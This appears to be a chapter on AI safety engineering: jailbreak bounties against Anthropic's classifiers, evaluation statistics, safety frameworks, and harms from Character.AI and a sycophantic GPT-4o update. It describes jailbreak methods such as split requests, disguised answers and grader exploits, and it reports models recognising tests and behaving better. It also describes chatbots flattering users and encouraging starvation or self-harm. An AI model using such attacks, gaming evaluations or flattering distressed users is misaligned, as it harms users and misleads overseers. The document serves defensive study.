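Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 were active over two months. It gave them ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer all ten. The mean estimate of the testers' total work, based on usage logs and their own reports, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

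None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine got more than six answered at that level, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grader, for instance with answers that scored well because they were very long.

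One apparent universal jailbreak came from an ordinary software error that let the system send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. So adversarial testing has to cover the code around a classifier as well as the classifier.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. To make a usable version, which covered only chemical weapons, the team trained smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts.

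| Measure | Claude alone | With the improved classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of real users' requests | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% more |

The extra refusals amount to about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, few enough that they could be due to chance. The bigger weakness in this evidence is that the version with these few extra refusals had faced only automated attacks. People had attacked a different version, which refused nearly half of all requests.

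### What 0.5% means over many attempts

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts against different defences. The prompts worked 14% of the time on a model with ordinary harmlessness training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. For a single attempt, 0.5% is very low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

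1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 460 attempts it reaches 90%. If the engineer cuts p to 0.0005, the chance over 200 attempts drops to about 10%, so it is worth reducing p even when it is already small.

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from refusals and adapt, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But an average of 0.5% could also mean that one request in 200 always works and the others never do. Someone who sends the same request 200 times then has a 0.5% chance of success, not 63%. A company can also notice repeated attempts. Anthropic says that in live use it could investigate users who keep setting off the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it finds a weakness. Engineers therefore record success per attempt, per request and per attacker, because the same defence can look strong by one measure and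 weak by another.

### The public test and the 2026 successor

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get the improved system, which had stopped over 95% of automated attacks, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

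The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a would-be poisoner could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced the remaining weaknesses to two kinds of attack. One splits a request into pieces that each look harmless, and the other disguises the answer so that it makes sense only alongside the question. Classifiers that check inputs and outputs separately handle both badly. These attacks also make the model less capable, so the answers an attacker gets may be wrong. On a test of graduate-level science, two of the attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% and 49%.

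The team replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. The new classifier worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a cheap first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes while writing. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score z for each token. A high score indicates probable harm.

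Training the probe presents a problem, because the labels cover whole conversations. A harmful answer may open with three harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to flag those would also flag innocent answers that begin the same way. Cunningham and colleagues gave each position t in the answer a weight in the training loss:

w_t = e^(z_t) / (the sum of e^z over all positions)

If three positions score −4, −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. Almost all the learning then happens where the probe detects harm, and the opening has little effect. The scores are also averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the filter.

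Testers in a bounty programme attacked each design, trying to get answers to eight questions. The paper defines a high-risk failure as a single attack that gets the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk failures | Relative computing cost | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
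| One classifier for question and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most convincing result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. The 87% fall in refusals it advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is measured against the 2025 paper's figure. The team's rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and measured against that, the fall is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

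The claim of greater robustness rests on very few failures. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They hadn't found one in the two-stage version either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

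In February 2026 AISI announced what it believed to be the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and gives comparable results from one release to the next. The objection is that it rewards engineers for patching weaknesses they already know about. A team's score improves when it fixes the cases in the set, even if the model is no harder for a new attacker to break. The test cases may even end up in the training data by accident.

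Evidence from both generations of testing supports this objection. Ganguli and colleagues found that a protection that had done well on fixed prompts failed against live workers. Sharma and colleagues tried to make their automated test fairer by holding back 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training data. Their classifiers did very well on this test, but the public later broke them.

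The usual reply is adaptive testing, in which attackers know how the defence works and adapt their methods to it. The results are harder to compare, because they depend on who takes part, how much they are paid and how long they try. One way to handle this is to report how much effort a break took. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

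Government testers see a similar spread. AISI found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. According to UKTN (2025), the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours, but AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

These gains cover a narrow set of harms. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, said that robustness varies a lot between kinds of harm, and that one model took about five hours to break for a narrow category of biological misuse. The speaker credited the improvement to companies' targeted investment, not to more capable models. The same chatbot may therefore have weaker defences against requests for a starvation diet than against requests for a pathogen.

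Willison was disappointed in 2025 that Anthropic had made universal jailbreaks the goal, since a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a novice building a weapon needs many correct answers in a row. If a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, its chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. That reasoning doesn't apply to self-harm or dieting, where one bad reply can do the damage, so an engineer at a companionship app should count every successful jailbreak, universal or not.

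The definition became a political matter in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the trigger "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as Willison noted. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, said it wasn't a jailbreak. She told Techzine that she was the only outside expert who had read the report behind the ban, and that it described the routine work of finding and fixing software faults.

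It is sensible to use both kinds of test. Engineers can run fixed sets every night to check whether old faults have returned. Adaptive testing shows how well a defence holds up against someone trying to break it, and engineers add each successful attack to the fixed set.

### Reading the results

All of this work involves reading unpleasant text. The conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected included hate speech, violence, child abuse and self-harm. Engineers who build classifiers also have to check examples that a model without harmlessness training has written to be as harmful as possible. Automation reduces the reading, but somebody still has to look at the failures that a grader can't classify with confidence, which can be the most unpleasant ones.

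Ganguli and colleagues consulted specialists in content moderation before they began. The researchers warned workers about the material and let them choose topics they could tolerate. A second group reviewed 1,000 finished conversations, with three people reading each. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. They shared a group chat with the research staff, and after ten tasks they received an optional survey about their feelings. Most reported few negative emotions, and some called the work fun.

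Those results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a permanent job. The reviewers were freelancers who could stop whenever they liked, and anyone who found the work upsetting may have left before the survey. An engineer responsible for self-harm failures has to read some of them, and may do so for years.

Employers' job advertisements give little information about this. OpenAI's robustness posting lists "mental health and wellness support" among the benefits but doesn't connect it to the work. Anthropic's alignment posting doesn't mention disturbing material. Applicants may want to ask how much of it the team reads each week, whether people can hand over a topic they find hard, and whether the company pays for counsellors who know this kind of work.

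## From 2023: evaluations that decide whether a model ships

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections the company would need at each one. Evaluations could now delay a release, whereas a successful attack or a bad test score could previously end in a research paper and another round of training. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

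These frameworks mostly rely on capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, such as help someone make a nerve agent. The tests should bring out the model's best performance, because an attacker will look for it. Propensity evaluations measure how often a model misbehaves, for example by encouraging a user to starve, and should resemble real use as closely as possible.

Capability tests can easily underestimate a model. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the tester takes several answers and keeps the best (Anthropic, 2026). If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore make a dangerous model look weak. Anthropic thought it was unlikely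 that it had substantially underestimated its models.

### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, along with bounties, adversarial testing and security controls |
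| New chemical or biological weapons | It can stand in for the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish its capabilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring practices |
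| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and assess alignment systematically |

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together give 9 times the effective computing power. A year at double the rate would give 9², or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

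Anthropic has loosened the link between these thresholds and a release. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic pledged to delay development that might be dangerous. Under a February 2026 change, it would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

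It also now publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and some internal ones every three to six months, instead of with each launch. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Shah had made a similar point to Wiblin in December 2025, arguing that written commitments don't bind companies.

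OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reached the "High" level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development as well. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leaders, who decided.

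Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", and the company tests models often enough to detect when they are approaching one. The September 2025 version required a safety case review before the external launch of any model that had reached one of these levels. In this review, the company examines the argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Shah recalled that critics had called the first version weak because it never used the word "commit". He thought that version gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do.

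According to Google DeepMind's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, engineers measure risk before and after mitigation in five areas: loss of control, automated machine-learning research, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Because computing and staff time are limited, they have to choose the measurements that will most inform decision-makers.

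### What makes a test worth trusting

The three frameworks leave engineers to work out how to make a test informative. According to Anthropic's now-closed advertisement for an *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards*, the engineer works out how to build tests that reflect real use and how to tell whether the graders are accurate, and looks for gaps in what the tests cover.

Evaluations can't cover everything. A company that wanted to test 20 kinds of harm in ten languages, at three conversation lengths, with and without tools, would have 1,200 combinations, and running 500 conversations for each would take 600,000 conversations. The engineer has to choose which combinations to test, based on how many people use them and how bad a failure would be, and keep a list of the rest. Without that list, a manager may think "no failures found" covers Portuguese conversations that nobody tested.

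In the same advertisement, Anthropic asks for experiments on how a model's safety changes with long conversations, tool use and different kinds of user. Methods that work go into pipelines that run during training, at launch and afterwards. The engineer also builds tools that let policy experts, who know the harms but may not write code, create their own tests.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* advertisement describes a job with more infrastructure work. Its example projects include dashboards that show results during weeks-long training runs, and systems that detect when a new version has lost some ability or safety property. Anthropic lists psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, among the useful backgrounds. Researchers in that field also have to infer a tendency from a limited set of answers.

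### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the company in the earlier crash-diet example wants to know, before releasing a new version, how often its companion character gives dangerous diet advice. The numbers are invented.

To define the behaviour, the engineer reuses the definition that clinicians checked for the mitigation, and counts a conversation as a failure if any reply in it meets that definition. The team sets a release limit of 5% before running anything, because limits chosen after the results come in tend to be just above them.

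To make the test conversations realistic, the engineer bases 200 scenarios on patterns in real, anonymised chats. In one, the user is an athlete with a weigh-in on Friday. In another, the user mentions dieting only after an hour of talk about school. A second model plays the user in ten variations of each scenario, producing 2,000 conversations. Simulated users often state their wishes too clearly and give up too politely, so the engineer mixes some of their messages with real ones and asks people to tell them apart. If people do much better than chance, the simulation needs work.

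The mix of conversations matters as much as their style. Suppose half the test conversations are short, with a failure rate of 1%, and half are long, with a failure rate of 8%. The average failure rate is 4.5%. If only a tenth of real conversations about dieting are long, the failure rate in real use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. The engineer should report the rate for long conversations separately, because the users who have them may be the most vulnerable.

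The engineer writes a grading rule to settle cases that might otherwise be graded inconsistently. For instance, a reply that describes a starvation diet to warn against it passes, while a reply that gives the same plan as part of a story fails. A model does the grading. It reads the whole conversation and must quote the sentence that broke the rule, so that a person can check its verdict in seconds.

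**Validate the grader.** Two clinicians label 400 conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. They agree on 94% and each marks a quarter as failures. Two people marking a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so the agreement beyond chance is

(0.94 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.84

Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. The reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project scored only 0.32 on a similar measure. If the clinicians had agreed as little, the engineer would have to rewrite the rule before testing any grader against it.

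After discussing their disagreements, the clinicians label 100 conversations as failures and 300 as passes. The grader catches 90 of the failures and wrongly flags 6 of the passes (2%). The engineer had to look for failures deliberately, because at a rate of 4.5% a random sample would need about 2,200 conversations to contain 100. Many of the failures came from an older, worse model. If they are more blatant than the new model's, the grader may catch fewer than 90% of the new model's failures.

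**Run it and correct the result.** The grader flags 120 of the 2,000 conversations, or 6%. Some of those flags are mistakes, and the grader has missed some failures. If p is the true failure rate, the flagged share should be

0.06 = 0.90p + 0.02(1 − p)

The first term is the failures the grader catches, and the second is the harmless conversations it flags. Solving for p gives

p = (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 4.5%

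So about 91 conversations really failed. The grader flagged about 82 of them and about 38 harmless ones, so nearly a third of its flags were wrong. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

If the 2,000 conversations were independent, the standard error of the flagged share would be √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000), or 0.53 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.88, as in the correction, gives 0.60 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the corrected share, from 3.4% to 5.7%.

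But the conversations aren't independent. Ten variations on the athlete with a weigh-in are likely to pass or fail together, so the tenth adds much less information than the first. For groups of m conversations with a correlation of ρ between members, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, this is 3.7, so the 2,000 conversations provide about as much information as 540 independent ones, and the interval is nearly twice as wide.

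The grader's error rates are also estimates. Six false alarms in 300 are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate from about 1% to 4%. The corrected failure rate would be 5.6% if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and 2.3% if it were 4%.

| Sources of error included | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, if all conversations were independent | 4.5% | 3.4% to 5.7% |
| Sampling, with related conversations | 4.5% | 2.3% to 6.8% |
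| Related conversations and uncertainty about the grader | 4.5% | 1.7% to 7.4% |

The estimate is below the 5% limit, but the true rate could still be above it. Generating more variations of the same 200 scenarios would help little. Using 1,000 scenarios with two variations of each would keep the total at 2,000 conversations and give an interval of 3.2% to 5.9%, before allowing for the grader's errors. The clinicians would help most by labelling more harmless conversations, because the grader's false-alarm rate affects the estimate much more than the share of failures it catches. Even if the grader caught just 83% of failures, the estimate would rise only to 4.9%.

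The engineer reports the estimate with its widest interval, the number of scenarios, the grader's error rates and the untested conditions. The report should also include the old version's results on the same scenarios. Comparing the two versions scenario by scenario removes much of the noise, because a hard scenario is usually hard for both. Someone should also read the failures, because a 4.5% failure rate made up of mild lapses warrants a different decision from one that includes a plan for a ten-day fast.

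### When a model recognises the test

These intervals are valid only if the model treats simulated users as it would real ones. If it recognises the test and behaves better, the measured failure rate will be too low, however large the sample. Suppose the model recognises 40% of the test conversations as tests and fails 1% of those, but fails 7% of the rest. The measured failure rate would be 4.6%, when the rate for real users would be 7%.

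Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The models were better at spotting tests in tasks that involved acting through tools than in chats.

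A model that can answer that question when asked may not think about it unprompted. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, counting only the suspicions it wrote down. Researchers also suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. This is better evidence than the 13%, because it indicates that recognising the test was improving the results.

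The problem remained in 2026. In its July policy, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could keep making a strong case against sabotage, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

Engineers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by starting from real conversations and removing giveaways, such as a company with an obviously invented name. They can also compare failure rates between conversations where the model mentions a test and those where it doesn't. That comparison depends on a readable chain of thought, which is another reason to keep graders from penalising what a model writes there.

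### From a result to a system card

Engineers do part of the work on a system card, since they supply the results and have to explain what conclusions those results support. This can be difficult, as it is with the threshold for automated research.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In April the company clarified the definition of doubled progress, which some readers had taken to mean doubled productivity.

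The August Risk Report then went to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

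The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 came out four days later. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its conclusion that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research. The threshold's definition allows for this, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

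No single evaluation could have settled the matter. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, then judges how much of the increase comes from automation and how much from extra staff or computing. An engineer can measure whether a model completes a research task, but needs further argument to draw a conclusion about the pace of a whole field. Under the July policy, Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold, so the verdict on one model can decide whether Anthropic has to show outsiders the full evidence.

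### The dispute over testing before release

In the transcript *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah argues that the safety field puts too much emphasis on testing what models can do before each release. Companies want to launch a finished model as soon as they can, so engineers are under pressure to make pre-launch tests fast. They can ask for more time, but only a limited amount, and they could often build a better test without the deadline.

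Anthropic's experience supports his point. In its 2024 review, the company admitted finishing one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The extra time had let its teams get better performance out of the model, which improved the tests. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Shah also thinks the benefit is small, because capabilities improve fairly smoothly. A company can set its alarm threshold well below the dangerous level and rely on a test of the previous model, or one from a month ago. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 60, the alarm threshold is 40, and scores rise by 5 points a quarter. Quarterly tests would trigger the alarm at least nine months before scores reached 60. Shah adds that a misaligned model could do more damage inside the company, where it has more permissions, and that a test before public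 release comes too late to prevent this.

He makes an exception for propensity. Small changes in post-training can have large effects on how a model behaves, so an old result is weak evidence about a new version. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says that before any launch, Google tests whether a model will help write suicide notes or incite violence, and won't launch it if the results are bad enough. The crash-diet evaluation is also a propensity test.

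The first reason to test capabilities before every release is that the safety buffer is hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In its 2024 review, the company said its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead, though it considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly. A buffer also lasts less time when progress speeds up. If scores in the example rose by 10 points a quarter, the nine months would shrink to three. Shah accepts that AI doing AI research could make progress much faster in calendar time, even if it stayed smooth relative to the computing and labour used. He gave the interview before Anthropic announced that it expected progress to double.

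Under Shah's method, outsiders have to trust a company's forecast about its own next model. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law under which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release if they found the risk unacceptable. Companies would also have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, which would answer Shah's objection about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

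Shah's preferred form of accountability is outside evaluators who have substantial access to a company and time to understand it. Amodei also wants evaluators to have access like an employee's, so the two differ mainly over whether a launch should wait for the evaluators' conclusions. Both also have interests at stake, since Google benefits from short launch schedules, and a law that binds Anthropic's competitors would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage for Anthropic.

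Shah's approach to capability tests is reasonable while progress is steady, provided the company measures its buffer and tests more often when progress speeds up. It works less well for safeguards. An older model's score may be a fair guide to the next model's knowledge of chemistry, but it can't show whether the new classifier blocks dangerous answers. Safeguards and propensity both have to be tested on the version that will ship.

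These tests don't have to take long if the engineers prepare them early. Before the new model has finished training, they can write the 200 diet scenarios, agree on the rule with clinicians and validate the grader. That leaves the 2,000 conversations to run at the end. They should still have people label a fresh sample of the new model's replies, because it may fail in ways that the grader wasn't tested on.

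## From 2024: harm to users changes the priorities

Safeguards against misuse are designed to stop users who try to get past them, which users in distress usually don't do. Someone in distress may like the reply that harms them, return the next day and never complain, so the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how often users are harmed this way.

A user can come to depend on a chatbot at the expense of friends or work. A model can encourage self-harm, or reinforce a user's delusion by agreeing with it. A character written for adults can end up in a romantic role-play with a child. Lawsuits against Character.AI and a faulty update to ChatGPT made these problems a much higher priority for engineers.

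### The Character.AI lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide seven months earlier after developing a deep relationship with Character.AI's chatbots. Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards against a relationship that drew him away from his family, and that it failed to respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). She also alleged that the chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist (IBTimes UK, *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

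An engineer would treat these allegations as separate faults. A classifier can detect a message about self-harm and trigger a helpline notice. Stopping a character from posing as a therapist requires training data and a rule for the people who write characters. A relationship that develops over months may never include a message that a classifier would flag.

Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar cases. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce age checks (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, called this "a step in the right direction" in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The Kentucky Attorney General objects that minors could still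 use other features, including Stories, where they set up scenarios between characters. He alleges that some of these stories are explicit.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. The terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because of the settlement, the court never decided whether the chatbots had contributed to Setzer's death.

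Kentucky filed its suit the same month and released an unredacted version in October. Besides the advice to starve, the complaint cites a chatbot that encouraged someone who was considering cutting themselves. NDTV also carried Google's reply that it had no role in developing Character.AI's products. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. The failed attempt is weak evidence about the chats in the complaint, which date from 2025, before the company added more safeguards. It is also weak evidence about the current product, because if one reply in 1,000 were harmful, a tester who collected 100 replies would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

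By December 2026 the company was in the middle of a bankruptcy sale. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, had won the auction for the platform. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* put the winning bid at $32 million including non-cash items. A Delaware court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. State and foreign investigations and private lawsuits were still open.

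Disney, which had offered jobs to most of the staff, was also due to get a licence for parts of the company's safety systems, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. If both deals close, most of the people who know how the platform's safeguards work may end up at a different company from the one that acquires the platform.

### How a flattering update reached ChatGPT

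The best-documented failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

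OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

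An invented example shows how this can happen. A user writes that they haven't eaten for two days and feel proud of it. The main signal scores a worried reply at 0.8 and an admiring one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. Two proposed changes each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to the thumbs signal.

| Weight on main signal / thumbs signal | Worried reply | Admiring reply |
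|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% (before) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% / 20% (either change alone) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 60% / 40% (both changes) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Each change passes when an engineer tests it alone, but together they make the admiring reply the winner.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release with offline evaluations, which run on fixed datasets and covered areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but hadn't yet made that research part of the process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on suicide and health.

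It then ran an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new model and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. The ratings in such a test include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become a reward signal, so the test was poorly suited to revealing what was wrong with that signal.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these subjective doubts and two sets of good numbers. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

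OpenAI watched early usage for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is much faster than retraining because the old model already exists, so a safety team has good reason to keep the last version ready to run.

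OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up information) as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and, for some releases, let volunteers try a model first. It also said it would describe the known limitations of every update, even small ones.

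An engineer can measure sycophancy by writing each question in two versions, one in which the user is proud of a plan and one in which the user doubts it. If the model endorses the plan in 80% of the proud versions and 45% of the doubtful ones, the 35-point gap shows how much its verdict depends on the user's opinion. Graders don't have to agree on whether each plan is good, so the test is much easier to grade than most tests of emotional harm.

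### Turning clinicians' judgement into grading rules

Models can fail people in distress in ways other than flattery, and engineers rarely have the training to judge these other failures. OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on an update to GPT-5 released on 3 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies from different models, and others analysed replies or advised on the general approach.

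The company put their advice into detailed guides that it calls taxonomies. Each guide describes the signs of one kind of sensitive conversation and sets out good and bad replies. The guide on emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and the company then used the guides to train and evaluate the model.

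In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers a grounding exercise, such as naming five things the user can see, and suggests contacting a professional or a friend.

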